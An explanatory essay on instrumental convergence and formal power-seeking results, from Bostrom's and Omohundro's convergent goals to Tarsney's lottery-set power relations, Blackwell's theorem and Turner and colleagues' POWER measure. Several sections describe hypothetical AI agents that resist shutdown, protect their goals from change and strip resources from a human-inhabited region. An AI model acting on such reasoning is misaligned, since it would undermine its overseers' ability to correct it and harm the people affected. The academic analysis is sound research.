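# Instrumental convergence and the space of possible goals: what it means for a resource or option to be valuable across many objectives

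## What does it mean for something to be useful for many different goals?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same means of achieving them, such as survival, information, money or raw materials. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, use the idea to reason about systems whose goals they do not know.

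Something has final value for an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is a means to something else the agent wants. For example, a woman might work on Saturdays to pay for a train ticket to see her sister. She wants the visit for its own sake, and the wages and the ticket only as means. If she gives up the trip and decides to learn the cello, the ticket is no longer useful to her, but the wages are as useful as before. Convergent instrumental goals are means that, like the wages, stay useful when the end changes.

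### Bostrom's definition

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" and this holds "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom then infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, still takes Bostrom's definition as a leading statement of the thesis.

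To say that something "increases the chances" of achieving a goal is to compare an agent that has it with the same agent without it. The comparison is clear for a goal like reaching a summit, which an agent either does or doesn't do. It is less clear for making as many paperclips as possible, because no number of paperclips counts as success, so we need a graded measure of how well the agent is doing. Sharadin makes a related point in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that the case for convergence needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support the dangerous kind of convergence.

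"A wide range of final goals" is the loosest phrase, because a wide range can still be a small share of all possible goals. Bostrom introduces the definition with a stronger phrase, describing objectives useful for "almost any final goal". Later writers word the claim differently, and Thorstad collects versions ranging from "a wide variety" to "almost any". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reads the idea as a claim about most final goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) presents it as the claim that certain subgoals help with any goal, even a trivial one.

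The phrase "a wide range of situations" matters because whether something is useful depends on the situation. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow sees a natural way to assign probabilities to the desires an agent might have, but not to all the decisions it might face. Gallow therefore fixes a decision and varies only the desires, so we still have to judge which decisions are typical.

Gallow and Thorstad both separate the claim that something is useful for many goals from the claim that agents are likely to pursue it, because a thing worth having may not be worth what it takes to get.

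### What is on the list

Bostrom names five convergent goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. His list builds on earlier work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading. People don't feel a drive to file a tax return, but filing one is a fairly convergent goal in modern societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

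In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) uses a chess-playing robot as an example for survival. Once someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess. If it ranks actions by how much chess they lead to, it will rank being off very low, even if it doesn't care about its existence as such. Bostrom adds that this holds only if the goal concerns the future and the agent can do something to advance it then.

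A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something with the same goals carries on. Bostrom therefore regards goal preservation as in a sense more basic than survival. To show why an agent would protect its goals, Omohundro describes one that loves books until someone tampers with it and makes it want to burn them. It then works against everything it used to want. Both Bostrom and Omohundro allow exceptions. An agent might add a taste for retribution to its goals, and let others see it, in order to deter attack. It might also delete a part of its goals that takes up a lot of storage and will probably never matter. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, go further and reject goal preservation as a convergent instrumental goal. They argue that an agent that drops a goal does not fail to serve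 a goal it has, because by then it no longer has that goal.

Omohundro argues that an agent has reason to improve itself because a faster algorithm, or a better way of learning, would benefit it over its whole future. An agent about to alter itself also has reason to study its own workings and state its goals explicitly, in case a careless change damages them. Bostrom groups knowledge with self-improvement. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is how much better the agent's best decision is with it than without it. Free information never has negative value in these models, and it has zero value if it would not change any decision. In practice, getting information takes effort, and an agent with good advisers may need little intelligence of its own. Bostrom also gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently,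 and digests part of its own brain.

Better technology is useful because it turns the same inputs into more of what the agent wants. Resources come last on both Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists, and most of the worry about AI is about them. Omohundro names space, time, free energy and matter, and holds that more of them helps with almost all goals. Bostrom's argument depends on technology, because raw matter serves more goals when an agent can make more things from it. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it has 32. But this holds only if the agent doesn't have to give up anything it cares about to get the extra resources. Bostrom says explicitly that an agent may have no reason to expand if it lacks the technology to use more resources, or if rivals have already taken everything within reach.

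Philosophers used this idea long before anyone applied it to machines. In Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", without fixing what the good is. He counted riches, reputation and friends as powers that help acquire more power, but saw that their worth depends on circumstances: a good general is worth more in wartime than in peace. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) needed a way to compare how well off people are without judging their plans of life. He proposed comparing their shares of primary goods, which a rational person wants "whatever else he wants": rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. In the preface to the revised edition, Rawls called his original account of these goods a serious weakness, because it left unclear whether they rest on human psychology alone or also on a moral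 ideal of the person. He decided that they also rest on a moral ideal, and redefined them as what people need as free and equal citizens. This is a much narrower claim than "whatever else he wants", even though Rawls was considering only human beings.

### The space of possible goals

Bostrom describes human minds as a small cluster in the space of possible minds. An artificial mind could lie far outside that cluster and care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. This view rests on his orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. The thesis has some exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent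 for long.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. It does not imply that all goals are equally likely or, as Bostrom notes, equally easy to build into an AI. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are drawn at random from the whole space of possible desires, but concedes that a system trained for some task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the many alternatives.

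Even if intelligence tells us little about goals, Bostrom sees three ways to predict what an intelligent machine would do. We may know what goals its designers succeeded in giving it, or we may know that it is a copy of a human mind and has inherited human motives. If we know neither, we can ask what it would have reason to do under any of a wide range of goals. Instrumental convergence is meant to supply this third kind of prediction. Bostrom cautions that we can then predict that the agent will pursue the convergent goals, but not the particular actions it will take to do so.

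### Writing goals as numbers

To compare many goals at once, theorists write each one as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent wants more. Suppose a woman who wants to see her sister assigns 1 to a weekend together, 0.6 to an afternoon and 0 to no visit. Her goal is then the list (1, 0.6, 0), which is a point in a cube. Every other point in the cube is another goal concerning the same three outcomes. With a thousand outcomes, the cube has a thousand dimensions. "The space of possible goals" is the set of all points in the cube.

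Outcomes are often uncertain, so agents choose between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If the late train gives the woman a 70% chance of the weekend and a 30% chance of no visit, its expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. A bus that guarantees her the afternoon has expected utility 0.6, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the train.

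Omohundro argues that a machine would maximize expected utility because other agents can exploit anyone who doesn't. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every leg. Bostrom finds arguments of this type less convincing, since an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit it loses little by being somewhat incoherent. Tarsney is sceptical of them too, and adopts expected utility only as the standard assumption about how to choose means well.

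Much of the mathematics of instrumental convergence comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It describes a goal more narrowly, as a reward function R that assigns a number to each state of the environment. A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state the agent might be in. As the agent follows a policy through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, it earns the discounted sum R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …. The agent's task is to find the policy that maximizes the expected value of this sum.

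The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount rate. The name can mislead because a rate near 1 here means the agent is patient, whereas in economics a high discount rate ordinarily means impatience. The discount rate matters for convergence because resources tend to bring rewards late. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now, or spend its time gathering materials and have a reward of 3 two steps later. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 today, so the agent gathers materials. A less patient agent with the same reward function but γ = 0.5 values the later reward at only 0.75, so it takes the immediate reward.

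Not every goal fits this form. Whether an agent visits each of ten islands exactly once depends on its whole journey, so a sum of rewards for being on particular islands cannot express that goal unless the states also record where the agent has already been. Tarsney lists the assumption of discounted, separable rewards as one limitation of the existing power-seeking theorems, and instead uses arbitrary utility functions over final outcomes.

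### Every goal, the average goal, and most goals

"Useful for many different goals" can mean useful for every goal, useful on average over goals, or useful for most goals. An invented example shows how these differ. Someone can have either £5,000 in cash or a sailing boat that would sell for £4,000. The table shows her chance of success under each of four goals. If success has utility 1 and failure 0, these chances are also expected utilities.

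| Her only goal | With the cash | With the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Learn Portuguese | 60% | 50% |
| Own a piano | 90% | 80% |
| Finish a novel | 50% | 40% |
| Reach a remote island | 10% | 90% |
| **Average** | **52.5%** | **65%** |

Neither option is better for every goal. If the boat would sell for the full £5,000, it would be at least as good as the cash for all four, because its owner could always sell it, and strictly better for the islander. Requiring an option to be at least as good for every goal is a demanding standard. Taken at face value, it rules out the usual examples of convergent goals, as Gallow shows with simple cases. An agent whose only aim is to destroy itself at once has no use for survival, and one that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible gains nothing by stockpiling resources first.

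The boat is better on average, by 65% to 52.5%. The average reflects how much each option helps, so one large advantage can outweigh several small ones. The result also depends on how much weight each goal gets. If the island goal has a weight of one tenth and the other three have three tenths each, the cash is better, by 61% to 60%.

The cash is better for most of the goals, three out of four. This count ignores the size of each advantage, but it depends on how the goals are divided. If "reach a remote island" is replaced with four separate goals, one for each of four islands, and the chances stay the same, the boat is better for four goals out of seven. Counting doesn't help in the full space of goals. Gallow proves that whenever two one-off acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each act. So "most" needs a probability distribution over goals, just as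 the average does. Tarsney therefore restates the thesis as the claim that an agent with randomly generated final goals is more likely than not to pursue the convergent ones. Gallow uses a weaker standard, counting an act as convergent if a random agent facing *n* options would choose it with a probability above 1/*n*. The best-known power-seeking theorems, by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, are also about most goals, in their case most reward functions.

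The claim about most goals is useful for predicting what someone else will choose. If a stranger is equally likely to have any of the four goals in the table, there is a three in four chance that she will take the cash. The averaged claim is useful for choosing before you know your own goal. Someone who must choose today, and will learn only tomorrow which of the four goals she has, should take the boat because it is worth more on average.

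## When is a resource or option useful for every goal?

A boat that its owner can sell for £5,000 is at least as good as £5,000 in cash, whatever she wants, because it leaves her every option that the cash would. Tarsney defines power using comparisons like this one, and proves that agents with unknown goals would tend to choose more power, in this sense, over less.

### Positions as sets of lotteries

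Tarsney describes an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others chance picks one with a known probability, and every path ends in one of a finite list of outcomes. A strategy is a plan for every choice the agent might face, and it may include tossing coins. Each strategy yields a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. A position's option set is the set of lotteries the agent can get from there. An agent that maximises expected utility values a position at the expected utility of the best lottery in its option set, regardless of how the agent got there or what else was on offer.

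Suppose a student will live in one of three halls, North, South or River, and has to name one on a form. The accommodation office gives half of the applicants the hall they name and splits the rest evenly between the other two, so a student who names North faces the lottery (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The two-hall form lets her name only North or South, while the three-hall form adds River. A priority form lists all three halls and gives her an 80% chance of the one she names and a 10% chance of each of the others. The table shows her expected utility with each form if she names the listed hall that is best for her goal.

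| Utility of North, South, River | Two-hall form | Three-hall form | Priority form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 0, 0.6, 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The three-hall form is never worse than the two-hall form, because she can fill it in as if River weren't there. It is better only if River is her favourite. The priority form is better than the three-hall form for all four goals, and for every other goal unless she likes the halls equally. Its advantage is 0.45 times the difference between the utility of her favourite hall and the average utility of the three.

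Each lottery over three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and each corner is a lottery that gives one outcome for sure. The student can choose at random which hall to name, with any odds she likes, so the two-hall form gives her every point on a line segment. The three-hall form gives her a small triangle that has this segment as one side. The priority form gives her a larger triangle that surrounds the small one.

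Tarsney defines a power relation for each kind of comparison. Under inclusion, one position confers more power than another if its set contains all of the other's lotteries and some more, as the three-hall form's set does compared with the two-hall form's. Under interiority, a position confers more power only if the other's set lies wholly inside its own, away from the edge, so that it extends the other's options in every direction. The priority form confers more power than both of the other forms in this second sense.

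### How strongly would unknown agents prefer more power?

To grade the claims, Tarsney imagines a random agent whose utility function is drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. First, swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change the probability, so the distribution favours no outcome over another. Second, every region of the space of utility functions has nonzero probability. Third, the agent has probability zero of assigning the same utility to every outcome, so it almost certainly cares about something. If two options tie, the agent picks one at random.

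A way of ranking positions is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two positions is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked one as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent takes it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions, so we don't need to agree on a particular one.

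Proposition 1 is that strict inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent. An agent with the larger set can copy whatever it would have done with the smaller one, so it never expects to do worse. To show that some agents expect to do better, Tarsney takes a lottery that only the larger set contains. The smaller set is convex, because the agent can randomise between any two lotteries in it, so a straight line (or, with more outcomes, a flat surface) can separate it from the extra lottery. The line corresponds to a utility function for which the extra lottery beats everything in the smaller set by at least some amount δ. Changing each outcome's utility by less than δ/2 leaves the extra lottery ahead, so a whole region of utility functions favours the larger set, and that region has positive probability. All other agents either prefer the larger set too or toss a coin. Agents therefore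 choose the larger set more than half the time, but not always, because some are indifferent.

Suppose the student never ranks two halls equally. She has a one in three chance of liking River best, in which case she takes the three-hall form. Otherwise the two-hall and three-hall forms are equally good and she tosses a coin. She therefore chooses the three-hall form with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3.

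Proposition 2 is that interiority is absolutely convergent. The best lottery in the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger set, so the agent can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more without leaving the larger set. The larger set therefore always offers something strictly better, unless the agent likes all outcomes equally.

Conversely, the separating line implies that if a position lacks even one lottery that another offers, some goal favours the other position. A position is therefore at least as good for every goal only if it offers every lottery the other does, and few real options meet that standard. Tarsney accepts that most choices, if not all, close off some possibilities while opening others. He defines looser power relations that can rank more pairs of positions, though still not all of them.

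### Survival

A destroyed agent can do nothing further, so destruction leaves it with only one lottery over outcomes, which is whatever will happen without it. Tarsney assumes that the agent could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. The set of lotteries available through survival then includes the lottery from destruction, usually in its interior.

This supposition leaves out goals that concern the agent itself. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to destroy itself immediately, which it can't do by surviving and sitting still. To include that goal, we would have to specify in each outcome whether the agent still exists, and then an agent that survives could never reach exactly the same outcome as one that destroys itself immediately. Sitting still and being destroyed can also lead to different outcomes because of other people, who might keep guarding an idle machine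 but ignore a wrecked one.

### Free information

An agent that learns something before it acts can still ignore what it has learned, so learning never removes a lottery from its options. Learning can also add lotteries, because the agent can make its act depend on what it finds out. Tarsney notes that this is closely related to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, state the theorem as the claim that a rational agent will make any free and relevant observation before choosing an act. An observation is free if it takes no money or time and means missing no other opportunity. It must also not affect anything on which the success of the acts depends. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the theorem in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

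Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem with a bet on a horse, Red Rum, that wins or loses one dollar. Suppose a tipster predicts a win half the time, and the horse has a 70% chance of winning after a favourable tip and a 30% chance after an unfavourable one. Without the tip, the horse's chance is 50% and the bet is worth nothing on average. A bettor who hears the tip bets only when it is favourable. The bet is then worth 40 cents, so listening is worth 20 cents on average. If the chances were 70% and 60%, she would bet whatever the tipster said, and listening would be worth nothing. It can't be worth less than that, because choosing the best act separately for each thing she might learn does at least as well as choosing one act for all of them. They compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income, which does at least as well by picking the best tax scheme for each American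 state as by imposing one scheme on them all.

The proof also relies on an assumption about how people learn, which fails in Ahmed and Salow's counterexample. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and a viewer can read it only to within one step. If the hand points at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these numbers are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even when it is odd. Likewise, an even number makes her two-thirds confident that it is odd. Suppose someone offers her two bets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the number is odd and the other paying a dollar if it is even. She would buy neither without looking. If she looks, she will buy the losing one, so she does better not to look.

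The example works only if she can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence she has received, and Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute this. They argue that the dispute is enough to show that Good's theorem is not a platitude. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as a general statement. The viewer could in principle look and then refuse both bets, so looking leaves her preferred plan available, but she knows she won't follow it.

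### Which source of information is better for every decision?

Good's theorem compares having some information with having none. The statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another for every decision. In this literature, an "experiment" is anything whose results have probabilities that depend on the state of the world, such as a medical test or a weather forecast. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) uses a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Each way of using an experiment to choose an action gives a list of expected losses, one for each state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, for any set of available actions, it makes possible every list that the other does. This is the same inclusion condition as before, applied to lists of losses instead of lotteries. Blackwell proves that one experiment is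 more informative than another exactly when it allows at least as low an expected loss in every decision problem, whatever probabilities the decision maker assigns to the states.

We can also compare two sources of information without considering decisions. Suppose one weather forecast is right on 90% of wet days and 90% of dry days, and another is right on 70% of each. Someone who hears the better forecast can reverse it at random one time in four, and the altered forecast will be right 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% of the time. She can therefore imitate the worse forecast and make any decision she could have based on it. Adding noise in this way is called garbling. By Blackwell's theorem, one experiment is more informative than another exactly when the other is a garbled version of it. In 1951 Blackwell proved this in full only for two states of the world. Sherman and Stein extended it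 for experiments with finitely many results, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof without that restriction.

A garbled source can't be better than the original. The converse is that if one source is never better than another, it is a garbled version of the other. To show this, *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) uses a game between two players. The first chooses losses and a way of acting on the weaker source, trying to find a case in which the weaker source does better than a garbled version of the stronger one. The second chooses the garbling. If for each case some garbling does at least as well as the weaker source, the game has an equilibrium in which a single garbling does so in every case. That garbling must reproduce the weaker source exactly, because the first player could exploit any difference by attaching a loss to it.

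Most pairs of sources fail the test. A cautious forecast might predict rain on every wet day and on half of the dry days. If wet and dry days are equally common, it is right only 75% of the time, and the 90% forecast is better for many purposes. But the cautious forecast is better for someone with equipment that rain would ruin, who loses 100 if she goes out on a wet day and 1 if she stays at home on a dry day. With the 90% forecast, the best she can do is ignore it and always stay at home, for an average loss of 0.50. With the cautious forecast, she can go out whenever it predicts a dry day, which reduces her average loss to 0.25.

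### Resources that produce more resources

The case for money, energy and computing power is weaker than for free information. Tarsney suggests that an all-purpose resource could put an agent's old options in the interior of its new ones, since it helps with whatever goal the agent sets itself, but admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". It is easier to defend the claim that the new options include the old ones, because an agent that can leave a resource unused without penalty can still do everything it could do before. For the old options to lie in the interior, the resource must help the agent shift probability between any outcomes, including those that money or energy can't influence.

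Tarsney's trees also don't specify how an agent gets its resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that uses resources to get more of them. The model divides the universe into regions, each with a state. At every step, the agent splits its resources among the regions and may hold some back. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there. The action it takes and the region's current state then determine the region's next state and the resources the agent gets back. These and whatever it held back are its resources for the next step.

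The agent halts after a finite number of steps. Its utility depends only on the final state of the universe and is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final state of each region. It always follows a plan that maximizes this sum. Resources here include any machine or technique that makes new actions possible, as well as whatever the agent needs to reach a distant region.

To isolate the value of resources, Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider an agent that is indifferent to one region, meaning that its utility doesn't depend on the region's state. The agent acts there only for the sake of other regions. They define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for a region that returns at least the resources it uses at every step and at some point yields new ones. They have in mind projects that eventually produce more resources than they use, such as building solar panels, but panels take time to generate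 the energy used to build them, and the formal definition allows no delay. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" first proves that if an optimal plan leaves enough resources idle for a cheap lunch in a region the agent is indifferent to, then some optimal plan takes new resources from that region. Adding the cheap lunch changes nothing the agent cares about and doesn't reduce its resources. For a free lunch, this holds for every utility function that ignores the region, because a free lunch can be added to any plan. But the result shows only that the agent has no reason to leave the resources alone, and the agent may have no reason to take them either.

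Their second theorem gives a reason. Suppose the agent can achieve at most 10 units of utility elsewhere without resources from the region, and a cheap lunch in the region would make possible a plan worth 14. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. The third theorem extends this to an agent that does care about the region, if it cares little enough. In this example, every optimal plan still takes resources as long as the best and worst states of the region differ in utility by less than 4.

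Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the model to a toy "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of *m* cells containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to maximize the number of 1s, weighted by region. If one region has zero weight, and the others start with at least *m* zeros between them, every optimal plan burns all of that region's 0s and 1s, or all but one. If two were left, the agent could burn them and end up with more 1s elsewhere. If the region has some weight, an optimal plan leaves at most one 0 in it, because with two the agent could burn one and use the energy to turn the other into a 1.

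Benson-Tilsen and Soares then suppose that humans live in one of the regions. An agent indifferent to that region would leave it alone only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. They find this implausible for the Earth, where sunlight alone brings about ten million joules a day to each square metre. The agent would trade with the inhabitants only if it gained more by trading than by taking what it wanted.

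Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the theorems about indifferent agents unsurprising, because an agent that cares nothing for humanity will not treat humanity well. The weight of each region in the Bit Universe is also an input to the model. If designers gave the human region a large weight, the agent would bring resources into it from elsewhere. This is a fair objection to treating the model as evidence about what AI systems will want. It doesn't fully answer Benson-Tilsen and Soares's worry about regions that the agent does value, because filling a region with 1s does not in itself give the people who live there what they want.

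The theorems cover many utility functions but only one kind of world, in which regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, the agent can keep idle resources without penalty, and it can work out the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no practical system could literally maximise expected utility. They also place the agent outside its environment, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. They can include other agents only by assuming that the main agent can predict the results of dealing with them. Thorstad observes that most later power-seeking theorems build instead on a model by Turner and colleagues.

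### When more options are worse

In these models, an agent can consider any number of options without effort. Gallow points out that considering more options takes longer, so it can be rational to want someone else to draw up a shortlist. Someone choosing from a hundred flats can still pick any of the ten a friend would have shortlisted, but visiting them all may take more time than the best flat is worth.

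Gallow also notes that having a larger menu than other people can cause resentment and competition. Tarsney's framework has to represent other people's actions in the tree as chance events with fixed probabilities. If a new option changes how they behave, those probabilities change, and the new set of lotteries may not contain the old one. This doesn't contradict Proposition 1, because the larger menu of actions no longer gives the agent a larger set of lotteries.

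This is also why people sometimes pay to lose an option. Suppose the staff of a shop can open a safe that holds £2,000. A robber who threatens them can expect to get the money, since it isn't worth risking their lives for. If the safe has a time lock that no one in the shop can override, and a sign on the door says so, the robber has little reason to come in. The lock improves the owner's prospects by removing an action. It works only because robbers can see that the staff are unable to open the safe, so a promise not to open it, which the staff could break, would be a poor substitute.

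Commitments can also protect an agent from its own later choices. Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their utilities won't change and that they will keep maximising expected utility. Someone who gives her car keys to a friend before a party is not certain of this. She could keep the keys and still take a taxi home, but she doesn't trust herself to do so.

### Is power useful by definition?

Gallow also objects more generally to claims that power is useful. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively with no downside, then it is bound to be useful, but birthday candles with no downside are useful in the same sense, and it would be silly to predict that superintelligent machines will carry them.

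Tarsney replies that Gallow's definition refers to the agent's own ends, whereas inclusion and interiority compare sets of lotteries without reference to ends. The propositions are elementary, but they are not true merely because of what "power" means. Tarsney also argues that they support more specific claims about survival, information and resources. Idealised results can still be informative, Tarsney adds, as Good's theorem is even though information is almost never free.

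This leaves inclusion open to the candle objection. By Proposition 1, a random agent is more likely than not to accept a free candle if it adds even one lottery to the agent's options and removes none. Strict convergence therefore doesn't distinguish survival from candles, but interiority does, because a candle doesn't help an agent shift probability towards whichever outcomes it prefers.

Tarsney's better reply is that agents would accept some risk to gain power. Suppose an agent can either keep its present position or take a gamble that will probably put it in a more powerful one but has probability *p* of an outcome it dislikes. If its present options lie in the interior of the set of options the more powerful position offers, it will take the gamble whenever *p* is small enough, whatever its goal. If that set merely includes its present options, it may not be willing to take any risk.

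For example, suppose the student can choose between the three-hall form and an application for the priority form. If the office loses the application, she will get the hall she likes least. With utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, the three-hall form is worth 0.65 and the priority form 0.86, so she will apply if the chance of a lost application is below about 24%. For other goals the limit is between about 17% and 38%, so every student who isn't indifferent between the halls would accept a 10% risk. However, if the priority form raised a student's chance of getting the hall she names from 50% to just 51%, a student with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 would accept a risk of only about 1%.

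## How can usefulness be averaged over many goals?

A harbour town and a mountain village each offer things the other lacks, so neither place's options include all of the other's. Someone who must choose between them before knowing what she will want there can still compare them by working out how well she would do in each place under each goal she might turn out to have, then taking the average for each place.

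### Choosing a menu before knowing your taste

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies someone who chooses a set of options now and will pick one item from it later. Suppose a man books a restaurant on Monday for dinner on Friday. One restaurant serves only fish, one only steak, and one both. He thinks he is equally likely to want fish or steak on Friday. If he wants fish, fish has utility 1 and steak 0.4. If he wants steak, steak has utility 1 and fish 0.2. His average utility is therefore 0.6 at the fish restaurant, 0.7 at the steak restaurant, and 1 at the restaurant that serves both.

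If he already knew what he would want on Friday, the third restaurant would be no better than the better of the other two. Kreps allows two menus combined to be better than either alone, and requires only that a menu be at least as good as any part of it. This is what "preference for flexibility" means. There is one further condition: if adding some dishes to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a longer menu that contains the first doesn't improve that one either. Kreps proves that anyone whose choices among finite menus meet these conditions acts as if the value of a menu M were

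V(M) = Σₛ max U(x, s),

where s runs over possible future tastes, the maximum is over the items x in M, and U(x, s) already includes the weight of taste s. The maximum is inside the sum because the man will know his taste when he orders. If he had to order on Monday, he would have to choose one dish for both kinds of day, and could get only 0.7.

The weights in this sum are hard to interpret because, as Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, representations of this type cannot separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about them. If the man thought a steak day twice as likely as a fish day, but cared twice as much about his dinner on fish days, he would rank every menu as before. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, let people choose among richer menus and show that the set of possible future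 tastes is then essentially unique, but the weights remain ambiguous.

Averages over an unknown agent's goals have the same problem, because they need a common scale for different goals. Tarsney puts all utilities between 0 and 1. This is harmless for predicting which position an agent would choose, since doubling an agent's utilities doesn't change its choices. But doubling them does double the weight of that agent's goal in an average. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure how well a person can achieve each goal by a discounted probability of reaching it. They note that this measure naturally ranges from 0 to 1, so no goal can dominate the total through enormous utilities. The measure also makes every goal count equally when fully achieved, which is a substantive choice about weights.

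*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a game in which an AI system, much like Kreps's diner, acts before it learns its objective from a human. Until then, it maximises its expected performance over the objectives it might receive. Turner also trains agents with a penalty for changing their ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals, and finds that this makes them more cautious even when those goals are random. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals also stays able to pursue the right one.

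### From menus to futures

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) apply this kind of average to Markov decision processes, the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning. Such a process consists of states, actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Turner and colleagues hold these fixed and vary only the reward function.

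What the agent chooses from is now a set of possible futures. To describe a future, they count how often the agent can expect to be in each state, and give a visit *t* steps from now a weight of γᵗ. The resulting list is the visit distribution of a policy π from a state s:

f(γ) = Σₜ γᵗ E[e(sₜ)],

where e(sₜ) is a list with a 1 for the state the agent is in at time *t* and a 0 for every other state. Suppose an agent starts in a hall, moves to the kitchen and stays there. With γ = 0.9, its visit distribution has 1 for the hall and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for the kitchen. If the hall has a reward of 0.2 and the kitchen 0.5, the policy is worth 1 × 0.2 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.7. Any policy can be evaluated for any reward function in this way, by multiplying each state's visits by its reward and adding up.

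Let F(s) be the set of visit distributions available from s. For a reward function R, the optimal value V*(s) is the largest total reward that any distribution in F(s) gives. The average optimal value is the expectation of V*(s) when R is drawn from a probability distribution D. This is Kreps's formula with visit distributions in place of dishes and reward functions in place of tastes.

Turner and colleagues make two adjustments to turn this average into a measure of power:

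POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

The definition of POWER subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent gets it whatever it does next. Otherwise, a state could score highly just because the distribution assigns it a large reward, even if the agent must leave immediately for one where it can do nothing. The visits in each list add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. After the subtraction they add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights on future states sum to 1. POWER is therefore the best weighted average of future rewards that the agent can get, averaged again over reward functions. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

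### Three states compared

Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition with three states. At the dead end, the agent can only stay where it is. At the middle state, it can stay or step to a neighbouring state, but it then has to come straight back. At the freest state, it can stay or step to a neighbour, where it can also stay. Each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

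| | Dead end | Middle state | Freest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | 5.00 | 5.79 | 6.50 |
| POWER | 1/2 | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 2/3 |
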